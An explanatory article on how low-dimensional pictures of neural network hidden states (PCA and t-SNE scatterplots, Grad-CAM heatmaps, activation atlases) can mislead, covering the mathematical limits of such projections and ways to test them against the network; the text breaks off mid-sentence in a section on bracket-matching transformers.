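# Illusory understanding from low-dimensional pictures of neural network representations

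## What the pictures show and what an illusion of understanding is

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, which a training procedure tunes on many examples. The network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a diagnosis or a guess at the next word. It does this in stages called layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and computes another. The lists between the input and the output are called hidden states, representations or activation vectors. They hold what the network has extracted from the input so far, but each list contains hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers, and people learn little by reading them. Researchers, engineers and physicians therefore look at flat pictures of these lists instead. It is disputed whether people who study the pictures come to understand the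 network or only feel that they do.

### Hidden states as points in space

Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. In the same way, a list of 2,048 numbers fixes a point in a space with 2,048 axes, one for each number, although nobody can picture such a space. Two inputs lie close together in that space when their lists nearly agree, number by number, so we can speak of distances, directions and regions among hidden states.

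The final layer of ResNet50, a widely used fifty-layer image classifier, turns each photograph into a vector of 2,048 numbers, which can be treated as a point (Dao and Lee, 2020, *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation*). A last, linear step turns that point into scores for the possible labels. For the network to classify well, this step requires only that flat boundaries can separate the classes. Dao and Lee's inference that photographs with the same label must cluster together is therefore slightly too strong, because a class may be long and spread out on its own side of the boundary.

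A language model produces many more points, because it computes a hidden state for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) ran 64 passages of 2,048 tokens through LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023, and recorded the hidden state at six places in each of its 32 blocks of layers. That comes to about 25 million points, each a list of 4,096 numbers.

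Everyday intuition is a poor guide to high-dimensional spaces. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) illustrates this with the normal distribution, or bell curve. In two dimensions it resembles a hill, with most of the mass near the middle. In many dimensions, nearly all the mass lies in a thin shell at a constant distance from the centre, like a soap bubble. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, concludes that nobody can look at a network without some prior mathematical interpretation, because someone must first reduce it to three or fewer dimensions. In his view, visualisation makes intuitive interpretation possible but also hinders it.

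### Scatterplots of projected hidden states

To make a scatterplot, a researcher runs a set of inputs through the network, records each input's hidden state at a chosen layer, and uses a projection method to reduce each hidden state to two numbers, which are the coordinates of a dot. The researcher then usually colours the dots by something already known about the inputs, such as the diagnosis. The projection method usually doesn't use these labels, so a patch of a single colour looks like a discovery.

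The common methods preserve different features of the data. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the two directions along which the points spread out most and discards the rest. The newer methods t-SNE and UMAP move the dots on the page until most near neighbours in the original space are also near neighbours in the picture.

*Real-time intraoperative diagnosis by deep neural network driven multiphoton virtual histology* provides a typical example. The paper studies a network that classifies small microscope images of tissue as cancerous or normal. It uses t-SNE to reduce the 512 numbers from the network's next-to-last layer to two for each image, then shows the image at that point. Green collagen fibres gather at the lower left, yellow elastin fibres at the centre left and blue vesicles at the upper right. The paper concludes that the network tends to group images with similar optical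 signatures and shapes.

The method leaves many choices to the person making the plot. For one of their plots, Ning and colleagues rescaled every hidden state to the same length, because the longer vectors of the later layers would otherwise have obscured all other variation. They dropped the first token of each passage, whose hidden state is often enormous. They also averaged over passages because there were too many dots to read, so each dot in the plot represents an average of hidden states rather than a single one. These choices are sensible, and Ning and colleagues state them openly, but a reader who sees only the plot cannot infer them.

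Only some patterns persist when these decisions change. The main pattern that Ning and colleagues report is a separation between the outputs of attention, which moves information between tokens, and those of the multilayer perceptron, which processes each token's state on its own. The separation appeared under PCA with and without the rescaling, and in UMAP plots of individual, unaveraged states. It also reappeared whenever they reran UMAP, which gives a somewhat different layout each time. The separation is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one setting. The overall shape of the LLaMA plots was less consistent. In three of the six runs they show, a few stray points stretched the axes and squeezed nearly everything else into a smaller area, in one case severely.

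Readers of a plot of this kind naturally take a cluster to be a category that the network has formed, and an empty gap to be a sharp boundary or a region for inputs unlike those the network was trained on. *Visualizing histopathologic deep learning classification and anomaly detection* contains a t-SNE plot of tissue images from 13 classes, to which it adds images of tumour types that were not in the network's training data. Most of the added images landed in the empty space, and the paper treats that location as grounds for confidently classifying them as outliers.

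Readers can draw similar conclusions from the distance between classes in a plot. *Deep Multi-Modal Skin-Imaging-Based Information-Switching Network for Skin Lesion Recognition* describes a plot in which acne is separate from dermatitis and melasma, while those two show a certain similarity, and suggests that they may look alike on the skin. Overlap between two classes suggests that the network confuses them. *OFS*, a study of skin cancer detection, is more careful on this point, noting that overlap in its plot may result from the projection and that the classes may separate along a dimension the plot does not display.

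Any of these conclusions may be correct, but whether the plot supports it depends on what the projection preserved, which the plot doesn't show. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (Minch, 2023) describes dimensionality reduction as lossy compression that is perfect only in trivial cases. Dao and Lee warn that even when a cluster is real, the picture may not explain why its points cluster.

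### Heatmaps over images and text

A heatmap usually concerns a single input. The simplest kind for photographs shows, for each pixel, how much a slight change to it would change the result. This is computed with the same calculus that engineers use to train the network. Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, applied it to a classifier of skin lesions. According to a 2019 summary of their paper, they traced the network's error back to the input, which gives three sensitivities per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. They then added the three together, ignoring plus and minus signs, and coloured the pixel by the total.

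The bright region fell on the lesion, and the summary describes the network as fixing most of its attention there and ignoring healthy skin. But the colours record only how sensitive the result is to small changes in each pixel, which doesn't establish that the network bases its diagnosis on the lesion, or on the features of the lesion that a dermatologist would use.

Grad-CAM, another common method, works with a late hidden layer instead of the pixels. Many image networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same computation to every patch of the image, so a layer holds a separate vector for each patch. Grad-CAM weights the numbers in each vector by their estimated effect on the chosen label, adds them up, and lays the coarse grid of totals over the photograph.

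Heatmaps of text often display attention weights, which govern how much each word of the input contributes when the network processes another word. Dao and Lee's example is a network that translates from English into French. The heatmap is a grid with French words along one side and English words along the other, and the brightest cell for "Je" is the one for "I". To calculate each weight, the network compares the hidden states of the two words, reduces the comparison to a single score, and rescales the scores so that the weights for each French word sum to one.

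In a scatterplot made by projection, the position of each dot comes from the network's hidden state, while in a heatmap over a photograph, only the colour of each cell comes from the network and its position comes from the photograph. People easily confuse the two because both reduce something large to a flat coloured picture and they often appear in the same article. *Assistant Diagnosis of Basal Cell Carcinoma and Seborrheic Keratosis in Chinese Population*, for instance, lists t-SNE (a projection) and Grad-CAM (a heatmap) as ways to make one diagnostic network interpretable.

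A heatmap also compresses a representation, in one respect more than a projection does. A projection keeps two numbers from each hidden state, while Grad-CAM may reduce a vector of 512 numbers at a patch to one. Two patches can then be equally bright even though their vectors have almost nothing in common, for example because one responds to fur and the other to water. This kind of heatmap indicates where in the image something mattered to the output, but not what it was.

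### Activation atlases

An activation atlas tries to show what a whole network layer represents at once. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) built one from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. They ran one million photographs through the network and picked one patch at random from each, giving a million vectors of perhaps 512 numbers. They used UMAP to arrange the vectors on a plane, then drew a grid over the plane and averaged the vectors in each cell. Finally, they used an optimisation procedure to generate, for each average, a synthetic image that would produce a similar vector in the network.

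The result looks like a map made of small icons. In a middle layer, animal heads occupy the upper left. Below them are fur, then legs, then bare ground, which gradually gives way to beaches and water. Printed text, people and fruit have their own regions. Viewers naturally suppose that the network stores its concepts in this arrangement, and that one could move from water to beach to rocky cliff inside it as one can on the page.

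Carter and colleagues warn that paths which look smooth in the projection may not be smooth in the original space. The layout can change a great deal with the settings of the projection method, and averaging over a badly chosen grid can hide important features. More fundamentally, the network builds its vectors by combining a few hundred neurons in different proportions, and a map of averaged samples shows none of that structure.

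### Faithfulness, the sense of understanding and actual understanding

People who argue about these pictures often confuse the picture's faithfulness, the reader's sense of understanding, and the reader's actual understanding. A picture is faithful if it matches what the network computes, in a stated respect and for stated inputs. The sense of understanding is the reader's feeling, on looking at the picture, that the network now makes sense. Actual understanding is the ability to correctly explain why the network gave a certain output, or to predict what it will do with a new input.

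A PCA plot may be accurate about the two directions it displays, yet a reader who sees the dots of two classes overlap may wrongly conclude that the network cannot distinguish them. Conversely, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can improve a user's functional understanding even if it does not reproduce the network's exact reasoning.

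Carter and colleagues tested the understanding they had gained from the atlas. In a variant that compares two classes, they noticed an icon on the "great white shark" side that seemed to combine a shark's teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching of a baseball. They predicted that a baseball would push the network towards "shark". When they pasted a small one into a photograph of a grey whale, the top label changed to "great white shark". They tried each of ten such patches on 1,000 images, and the label changed to the predicted class about two times in five.

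That success rate is modest and comes from one network, and the authors add that many comparisons yield no such patch. Still, it is evidence of some actual understanding, gained from a picture with known distortions. In this variant, however, t-SNE arranged the icons only vertically, while horizontal position showed how strongly each activation favoured one class over the other. The prediction relied mainly on horizontal position, so it depended little on distances that a projection had produced.

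Readers have an illusion of understanding when they think they can correctly explain or predict more than they actually can. Psychologists have documented a similar gap for everyday devices, which they call the "illusion of explanatory depth". A faithful picture can still leave a reader with an illusion, and an unfaithful one may not, because the reader may know its defects and discount them. Researchers can test a picture's faithfulness with only the picture and the network, but to test for an illusion they must also measure a reader's confidence and accuracy.

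Two terms mark the opposing positions in the philosophical dispute. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) uses "ersatz understanding" for the false impression of understanding that people get from after-the-fact rationalisations of an opaque system, including heatmaps. Approximate understanding is a real but partial grasp gained through a simplified or distorted model. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* says that idealised models in science can provide this kind of genuine understanding even though they misrepresent their targets.

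## What mathematics says a two-dimensional picture must lose

Geometry determines part of what a two-dimensional picture loses, so mathematicians can work that part out without training a network or testing readers. No method can generally preserve all the distances among many high-dimensional points when it plots them on a plane. Each method also loses other information because of its particular formula.

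### Variance and relevance in PCA

PCA is the easiest projection to analyse, because it needs only linear algebra. Take N hidden states h₁, h₂ and so on, with average m. Their covariance matrix is

S = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ − m)(hᵢ − m)ᵀ

The principal components are the unit vectors v for which Sv = λv, where S is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. They are ordered from the largest λ to the smallest, and each λ is the variance of the hidden states along its v. A PCA plot places the hidden state h at the coordinates v₁·(h − m) and v₂·(h − m), where m is the mean hidden state. Captions often give the share of the total variance along these two directions, which is λ₁ + λ₂ divided by the sum of all the λs. No other pair of perpendicular directions accounts for a larger share.

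A two-dimensional plot can capture nearly all the variance in a hidden state and still show none of the information that determines the network's output. Let a hidden state be the three numbers (10a, 5b, 0.5c), where a, b and c are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the network's output be c. The variances along the three axes are 100, 25 and 0.25. Because a, b and c are independent, the axes are the principal components. The first two account for 125 of the total variance of 125.25, or 99.8%, but a plot of them leaves out c.

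The plot consists of four dots, at (10, 5), (10, −5), (−10, 5) and (−10, −5). Each dot represents two overlapping hidden states, one with c = +1 and one with c = −1. Someone who knows where a hidden state falls in the plot can predict the output no better than chance. But the network's next layer recovers the output perfectly by doubling the third number.

The same point holds for any output that is a weighted sum of the hidden numbers. Its variance is Σ wᵢ²λᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight along the i-th component. PCA ignores the output and ranks the components only by their variances λᵢ, so a direction with little variance and a large weight can largely determine the output and still be left out of the picture. Rescaling does not fix this. If we divide each of the three numbers by its standard deviation, all three variances become 1 and every plane through the data holds two-thirds of the variance,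 so PCA ranks a plane that includes c no higher than any other.

The toy case shows that a plot whose axes hold 99.8% of the variance is not necessarily faithful to what the network computes. It does not imply that real networks keep what matters in their smallest components, although researchers have found trained networks whose top components miss a feature.

### Curves that PCA draws from random walks

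PCA can also produce a striking shape from data that contain no pattern. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied plots of a network's weights as they change during training. For comparison they took a random walk, in which each position is the last position plus an independent random step. They proved that when the walk is long and the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, the k-th principal component holds a share of

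6 / (π²k²)

of the variance. That is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second, which they round to about 80% for the two together. A caption reporting such a figure would suggest that the process was essentially two-dimensional, when in fact every step went off in a new direction.

The shape of the projected path is fixed as well. At step t of an n-step random walk, the position along the k-th component is proportional to cos(πkt/n). With θ = πt/n, the first coordinate follows cos θ and the second follows cos 2θ, which equals 2cos²θ − 1, so the plotted path is a parabola. Other pairs of components give other Lissajous curves, the looping figures that two combined oscillations trace. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched these curves very closely. This happens because in so many dimensions each random step is nearly perpendicular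 to all the others. The distance between two positions then depends almost entirely on how many steps separate them, so every such walk has nearly the same shape.

They then recorded the roughly 25 million weights of a ResNet-50 as it learned to classify photographs, and found that the PCA plots from the middle of training strongly resembled those of a random walk. But the first component held more variance than it would in a random walk, especially late in training, which suggests that the weights also drifted in a consistent direction. So the plots did contain some information about training, but only in how they departed from the random-walk curve.

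They also have a result, relevant to the toy case, about a random walk in a bowl that is steeper in some directions than in others. This is a simple model of training in which the height of the surface is the network's error. After enough steps, the PCA plot mostly shows the shallow directions, where movement changes the error least, even if there are few of them.

Although this work concerns weights rather than hidden states, the proof covers any long sequence of vectors built from independent steps, provided there are far more dimensions than steps. A smooth arc in a PCA plot of hidden states, ordered by layer or by position in a text, is therefore weak evidence of an orderly computation until someone compares it with the arc a random walk would produce.

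### How many dimensions the distances need

At most three points in a plane can all be equally far apart. They form an equilateral triangle, and the only point in the plane equally far from all three corners is the centre, which is too close to them (0.58 away if the sides have length 1). A space of d dimensions can contain at most d + 1 equidistant points, so the 2,048-dimensional space of ResNet50's final hidden states can contain up to 2,049. If a network kept ten classes equally distinct, every two-dimensional plot of them would make some pairs look more alike than others.

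Crowding affects less regular data too. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, consider n points scattered at random over the surface of a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1, and a rule that places them as dots in a disc of radius B on the page. The typical gap between neighbouring dots is of the order of B/√n. They show that for any such rule, up to a slowly growing factor, nearly every dot has another dot this close to it whose original lay at least 0.2 away on the sphere.

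How many dimensions would be enough? The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a classic theorem about random projections, gives an answer that depends on the number of points and the error we will tolerate, but not on the original dimension. In the form that scikit-learn's *johnson_lindenstrauss_min_dim* uses (scikit-learn is a standard Python library for data analysis), a random projection of n points keeps every squared distance within a fraction ε of its true value, with good probability, if the number of dimensions is at least

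4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

For 10,000 points and an error of 10%, the formula gives about 7,900 dimensions. That is more than ResNet50's hidden states have, so the guarantee offers no reduction for them. With an error of 50%, the formula still gives 442 dimensions.

These numbers are sufficient, but a particular set of points may need far fewer dimensions. Hidden states that lay on a plane, for example, would lose nothing in a two-dimensional plot. But Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, proved that for almost any tolerance ε, some sets of n points need a number of dimensions proportional to ε⁻² log n. Their proof covers every possible map, including non-linear ones such as t-SNE and UMAP. Mathematicians are still refining the bound for cases where the permitted error is very small relative to the number of points. In one such case, according to *The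 Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2026), the required number is on the order of n log log n / log n, which is not much less than one dimension per point.

A weaker requirement than accurate distances is that the picture correctly show which of two points is nearer to a third. Guessing gives the correct answer half the time. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) proves that, for some datasets, no map does appreciably better than guessing once the number of dimensions falls below a fixed fraction of the number the data need.

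### The t-SNE formula and the constant it ignores

Nobody who uses t-SNE expects it to keep all distances. It works with a measure of neighbourliness instead. Write D(i,j) for the squared distance between hidden states i and j. From the standpoint of point i, the affinity of point j is

p(j | i) = exp(−D(i,j) / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−D(i,k) / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over every point k other than i. Affinity falls off steeply with distance, and σᵢ sets how steeply. The user chooses a "perplexity", which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the program adjusts every σᵢ to match it. Averaging the two standpoints over all n points gives each pair a single affinity:

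p(i,j) = (p(j | i) + p(i | j)) / 2n

On the page, t-SNE measures the affinity of two dots by a formula that falls off more gently. With E(i,j) for their squared distance in the plot,

q(i,j) = (1 + E(i,j))⁻¹ / Σ (1 + E(k,l))⁻¹

where the sum now runs over all pairs. The program starts from a random scatter or some other initial layout, then moves the dots step by step to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of affinities,

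KL = Σ p(i,j) log (p(i,j) / q(i,j))

Because each term carries the factor p(i,j), a layout pays heavily for separating true neighbours and little for putting strangers side by side.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves all the affinities unchanged. In the first formula, this multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), so the factor cancels. t-SNE therefore has exactly the same possible outputs for the altered data as for the original.

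To see how much this can conceal, take two equal clusters in which points of the same cluster have a squared distance of 1 and points of different clusters a squared distance of 4. (Bergam and colleagues prove that such arrangements exist.) A common measure of how well clusters separate is the silhouette score,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Scores near 1 mean clear separation and scores near 0 mean almost none. Here a = 1 and b = 2, so the score is 0.5. Now add 100 to every squared distance, to get 101 and 104. The distances become 10.05 and 10.20, and the score falls to about 0.015. In the altered data a point is barely closer to its own cluster than to the other one. The t-SNE plot can still be the same, dot for dot.

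We can construct the altered data by giving each point its own axis and moving it √50 along that axis, which adds 50 + 50 to the squared distance between any two points. In a network, this would correspond to hidden states that share a weak class signal but each carry a lot of information specific to one input.

Bergam and colleagues prove more generally that for any dataset and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original's and whose t-SNE outputs are identical at every perplexity. They built such an "impostor" for 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers, and its t-SNE plot was essentially indistinguishable from that of the real cells.

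The width of a gap in a t-SNE plot is not a reliable measure of how different two classes are, such as the skin conditions that seemed close or far apart in one published plot. The impostor keeps the order of all the distances, so each point has the same nearest neighbours as before, and the plot can correctly show which points are close without showing how close they are. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge a benefit, which is that t-SNE filters out independent noise that adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance in high-dimensional data. When they drew two clusters with noise in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more uniform as the dimension increased, but the plots barely changed. This is useful for finding out whether a weak grouping exists, but it misleads someone who wants to know how much of the hidden state the grouping accounts for.

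Many people run PCA before t-SNE, which breaks the exact cancellation. But in experiments with two clusters in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores.

### Near-identical data, added points and outliers

A second theorem runs in the opposite direction. A layout is stationary if the pulls on every dot balance, so that the program would stop there. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any two stationary layouts of n dots, however different, there are two datasets, one for each layout, whose squared distances agree pair by pair to within any chosen margin, such as 1%.

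The proof also uses the fact that scaling all distances by the same factor leaves t-SNE's outputs unchanged, just as adding a constant to every squared distance does. We can shrink any dataset until its distances are tiny, then add 1 to each squared distance. The t-SNE outputs stay the same, but all the points are now almost equally far apart. Two datasets with entirely different plots can therefore be given almost the same distances without changing either plot. In a demonstration with 200 nearly equidistant points, changes of at most 1% produced strikingly different plots.

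These changes were chosen to do harm, and the theorem does not imply that ordinary noise would have the same effect. But near-equal distances are common in high-dimensional data, so real datasets may well fall in the unstable region. A cautious analyst would therefore want more evidence than a plot that stays the same when the random starting layout changes, because that test does not alter the distances.

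Adding a single point can also destroy the clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE displayed clearly, then added one point at the average of all 400. In high dimensions, this central point is closer to most of the others than they are to one another. It became the nearest neighbour of almost every other point, which weakened the affinities within each cluster, and the clusters disappeared. The PCA plot hardly changed. They repeated the experiment with the language model RoBERTa's 1,024-dimensional representations of 2,225 BBC news articles. Adding 220 such central points halved the t-SNE plot's silhouette score for the articles' five topics.

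t-SNE can also hide outliers. The affinities p(j | i) from any point i sum to 1, however far away i is, so t-SNE pulls even an extreme outlier towards other points. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the gap between it and all the other points, divided by the diameter of those other points, or by 1 if the diameter is smaller. They prove that for any large dataset, this measure cannot exceed about 3.27 in a stationary t-SNE layout. In practice they seldom saw it exceed 0.2. When they plotted 5,050 records of financial activity, including 50 fraudulent ones that lay outside the rest, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the other records, whereas PCA kept most of them apart.

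This limits what we can conclude from the tissue example described earlier, where images of unfamiliar tumours fell into the empty space of a t-SNE plot and so counted as outliers. A dot in empty space may be unusual, but a dot inside a familiar cluster, or on its edge, is weak evidence that the input is familiar.

The proofs apply to t-SNE. For UMAP, Bergam and colleagues offer only experiments, with broadly similar results. UMAP produced similar-looking plots for the blood cell data and its impostor, though the clusters were in different positions. It placed far outliers deeper inside clusters than t-SNE did, but a single central point disrupted its plots less.

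### Proofs that t-SNE preserves clusters

Earlier mathematical work on t-SNE was favourable, and it still stands. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that the dots of a well-separated cluster draw together during "early exaggeration", an opening phase in which the program multiplies the attraction between dots by a constant factor. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, pointed out that this does not rule out all the clusters shrinking into the same spot. By also tracking the centre of each cluster, they proved that the centres stay apart.

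Their theorem has two main conditions. First, the distances within a cluster must concentrate around a typical value. If the square of that value is b, no two points in the cluster may have a squared distance below b/(1 + γ), and every point must have a squared distance of at most b to at least 51% of its cluster. Second, points in different clusters must have a squared distance of at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two clusters' b values, where n is the total number of points. The number γ sets how strict both conditions are. If these conditions hold and no cluster is too small, t-SNE with early exaggeration will, with high probability, produce a plot in which every dot is at most half as far from the dots in its own cluster as from any dot in another cluster.

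This result is strong because the clusters need not be very far apart. For round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, each with a radius of about √d, Arora and colleagues require only that the centres be about d^(1/4) apart, up to logarithmic factors. When d = 2,048, the clouds have a radius of about 45, but their centres need to be only about 7 apart. Linear methods such as random projection need a separation on the order of √d to do as well in two dimensions. When Arora and colleagues plotted ten Gaussian clouds whose centres were half a radius apart, t-SNE separated them, while PCA and random projection merged them into a uniform mass.

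The theorem's settings differ substantially from ordinary practice. As restated in *EmbedOR* (2025), it applies only when the number of clusters k is well below n^(1/5), where n is the number of points, and the exaggeration factor is well above k²√n log n and well below n. For 10,000 points, n^(1/5) is about 6. With two clusters, the factor would have to be well above about 3,700 and well below 10,000, whereas Li and Mossel give the usual factor as 12. *EmbedOR* also notes that the data must be increasingly well behaved as the number of points grows.

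Even without these restrictions, the theorem by Arora and colleagues would not contradict Bergam and colleagues. It shows that clustered data give clustered plots. Inferring clustered data from a clustered plot requires the converse, which does not hold when "clustered" refers to distance, because of the added constant.

Li and Mossel raise a different doubt, about the quantity t-SNE minimises. If the data are more than three equidistant points, every pair has the same affinity, and the best layout gives every pair of dots the same affinity too. In a plane, that many dots can be equally far apart only if all the distances are zero, so the best layout puts every dot on one spot. They also prove that nearly all the dots in the best layout fall within a tiny disc when the data are random points on a high-dimensional sphere, all the σᵢ have the same fixed value, and the number of points grows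 with the dimension at a suitable rate.

In practice, t-SNE seldom reaches its best layout because it stops at the first stationary layout it finds. Li and Mossel consider that the method may work partly for this reason. Their numerical examples have too few dimensions to settle the question. The most likely explanation of those examples is that t-SNE separates genuine clusters correctly but arranges the dots within each cluster badly, placing many next to dots whose original points were not close.

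### Neighbourhoods in any low-dimensional picture

t-SNE and UMAP are usually defended on the grounds that a plot need not preserve distances as long as it preserves neighbours. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) examines whether any method could preserve neighbours. It describes the data as a list of which pairs of points are neighbours. A picture preserves the list if there is some distance r such that all neighbours are closer than r and all non-neighbours are at least αr apart. With α = 1, a reader could recover the whole list by checking which pairs are closer than r. Smaller values of α allow some non-neighbours to be closer than r too.

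Suppose one point, the hub, has many neighbours, no two of which are neighbours of each other. To preserve these relations, a two-dimensional picture must place every neighbour less than some distance r from the hub and at least r from the other neighbours. Any two neighbours must then be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the hub, so the picture has room for only five. Higher-dimensional spaces have room for many more, and a typical hidden state may well have more than five such neighbours.

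Snoeck and colleagues prove that exact recovery in Euclidean space needs at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions for all but a vanishing fraction of possible neighbour lists on n points. By that formula, 50 points are already too many for a plane, and 10,000 points need more than 660 dimensions. They also consider a much more permissive case, with α below 1 and any space that has a notion of distance. The required number of dimensions then grows only with log n, but no fixed number is enough for every n.

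Snoeck and colleagues conclude that two- and three-dimensional plots must misrepresent part of the neighbourhood structure. For actual hidden states, this goes a little beyond the proof. In the theorem's typical list, any two points have an even chance of being neighbours, whereas analysts of real data usually give each point a few dozen neighbours out of thousands. For lists in which every point has the same small number k of neighbours, Snoeck and colleagues show that about k² log n dimensions suffice for exact recovery, and that most such lists still need a number that grows with n. Some lists are easy, such as points along a line or around a ring. The constants in the permissive case are also weak. With α = 1, the bound for general lists does not rule out even a plane until n passes about a million. The hidden states of a particular network may be among the easy cases, and we can only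 find out by measuring.

Snoeck and colleagues tested whether clear clusters make the task easier, using random lists in which two points are neighbours with probability p if they belong to the same cluster and with a lower probability q if they do not. When all points within a cluster are neighbours (p = 1) and some overlap is acceptable, the lower bound depends only on the number of clusters, not on the number of points. For any α above 1, however, the bound grows with log n no matter how pronounced the clusters are. They see no conflict with the theorem of Arora and colleagues, which concerns the overall division into clusters rather than which points are neighbours. A flat plot of a network's hidden states could thus display the classes correctly but often show the wrong neighbours for an individual input.

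### Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50

Heatmaps over photographs avoid the crowding problem, but Grad-CAM reduces the whole vector at each patch to one number. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the method for convolutional networks in general, and for a ResNet-50 we can calculate exactly how much information is lost.

When the input is a photograph of the standard size, 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 locations and computes 2,048 numbers at each. Write A(x,y,k) for the k-th number at location (x,y), and s for the score of the class that interests us. Grad-CAM first finds how strongly the score responds to the k-th number, averaged over the 49 locations:

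g(k) = (1/49) Σ ∂s/∂A(x,y,k)

It then uses these weights to add up the numbers at each location,

M(x,y) = Σₖ g(k) A(x,y,k)

and replaces any negative total with zero. The 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 activations have become 49 numbers, which software then enlarges and colours to cover the photograph.

After its last convolutional layer, a ResNet-50 does something very simple. It averages each of the 2,048 numbers over the 49 locations, multiplies the averages by a set of weights w(k) for the class, adds the products, and adds a constant called the bias. A small change in A(x,y,k) therefore changes the score by w(k)/49 times as much, at every location, so g(k) is just w(k)/49. Each cell of the map, before the removal of negative values, is then

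M(x,y) = (1/49) Σₖ w(k) A(x,y,k)

Before negative values are removed, the map's 49 cells add up to the class score minus its bias. For this kind of network, the full map therefore shows exactly how much each location contributed to the score, which is a better guarantee than any of the scatterplots provides. Removing the negative values weakens this guarantee, because locations that counted against the class then look the same as those that made no difference, and the visible cells may add up to more than the score.

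However, the account does not show what was at each location. A cell depends on its 2,048 numbers only through one weighted sum, so changing the numbers in any direction perpendicular to the weights leaves the cell the same. There are 2,047 independent directions of this kind, though the layer's numbers cannot be negative, which limits how far some of these changes can go. With just two numbers and weights of 1 and 1, the activations (4, 0) and (0, 4) give the same colour although they have no feature in common. With weights of 1 and −1, (4, 0) and (9, 5) also give the same colour, because in (9, 5) strong evidence against the class partly cancels strong evidence for it.

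The lost directions can affect the network's decision. Each class has its own weights, and a change perpendicular to the weights for "dog" will generally not be perpendicular to those for "cat". Two photographs could therefore have identical heatmaps and scores for "dog" while the network labels one a dog and the other a cat.

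## Testing projected hidden states against the network

The theorems don't determine how much a two-dimensional picture of a particular network leaves out, so researchers have to test the picture against the network. A useful test must give a different result when the picture is misleading than when it is accurate.

### What makes a picture testable

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos ask researchers for specific hypotheses that an experiment could refute, and show how to improve one in stages. They start with the claim that neurons which respond selectively to one feature are "the foundation" of how a network functions. Nobody can refute this, because it is unclear what we would observe if it were false. The claim that such neurons exist is refutable but weak, since they might exist and do nothing. A better hypothesis predicts the result of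 a specific intervention. If selective neurons are necessary for the highest accuracy, switching them off should lower it.

Their strongest version also predicts the size of the effect and includes a competing explanation. Switching off neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, with a larger drop for more selective neurons. If the network instead relies on combinations of neurons, removing the combination that represents curves should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons.

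Most claims people draw from scatterplots are only that a pattern exists, such as that the hidden states cluster by diagnosis. Such a claim may be true even if the later layers don't use the clusters. Leavitt and Morcos recommend comparing results with a baseline and measuring patterns instead of judging them by eye. They also advise researchers to be more skeptical of a picture the more intuitive it feels.

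One way to check a projection method is to test it on a system whose structure is already known. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, built a bank of 28 artificial edge detectors that varied in the frequency, angle and phase of the edges they responded to. They looked for these properties in the components that several projection methods extracted. PCA found frequency and phase but missed angle, whether they kept three components or six. Independent component analysis, which doesn't require its components to be perpendicular, found all three properties. Dey and colleagues judged success by looking at images generated along each component, and they acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias.

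A trained network comes with no answer key, but researchers can put the simplified representation back into it. They take a copy of the network, replace each hidden state h with its projection, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the copy's behaviour with the original's. If the columns of the matrix V are the perpendicular directions that the picture keeps, the replacement is

h′ = V Vᵀ h

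The vector h′ agrees with h along the directions shown in the picture and is zero along all others. If the network behaves differently with h′ in place of h, the picture left out something the network uses. The test suits linear projections such as PCA better than t-SNE, which provides no formula for turning a dot back into a hidden state.

### Transformers that match brackets

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) ran this test on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The transformers were tiny, with two layers and 32 numbers per hidden state. Their task was to predict the next symbol in strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. After "( [ ] {", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "}", because "{" is the most recent bracket still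 open.

In an attention layer, each position in the string has a query vector q and a key vector k, both computed from its hidden state. The weight that position i gives to position j is

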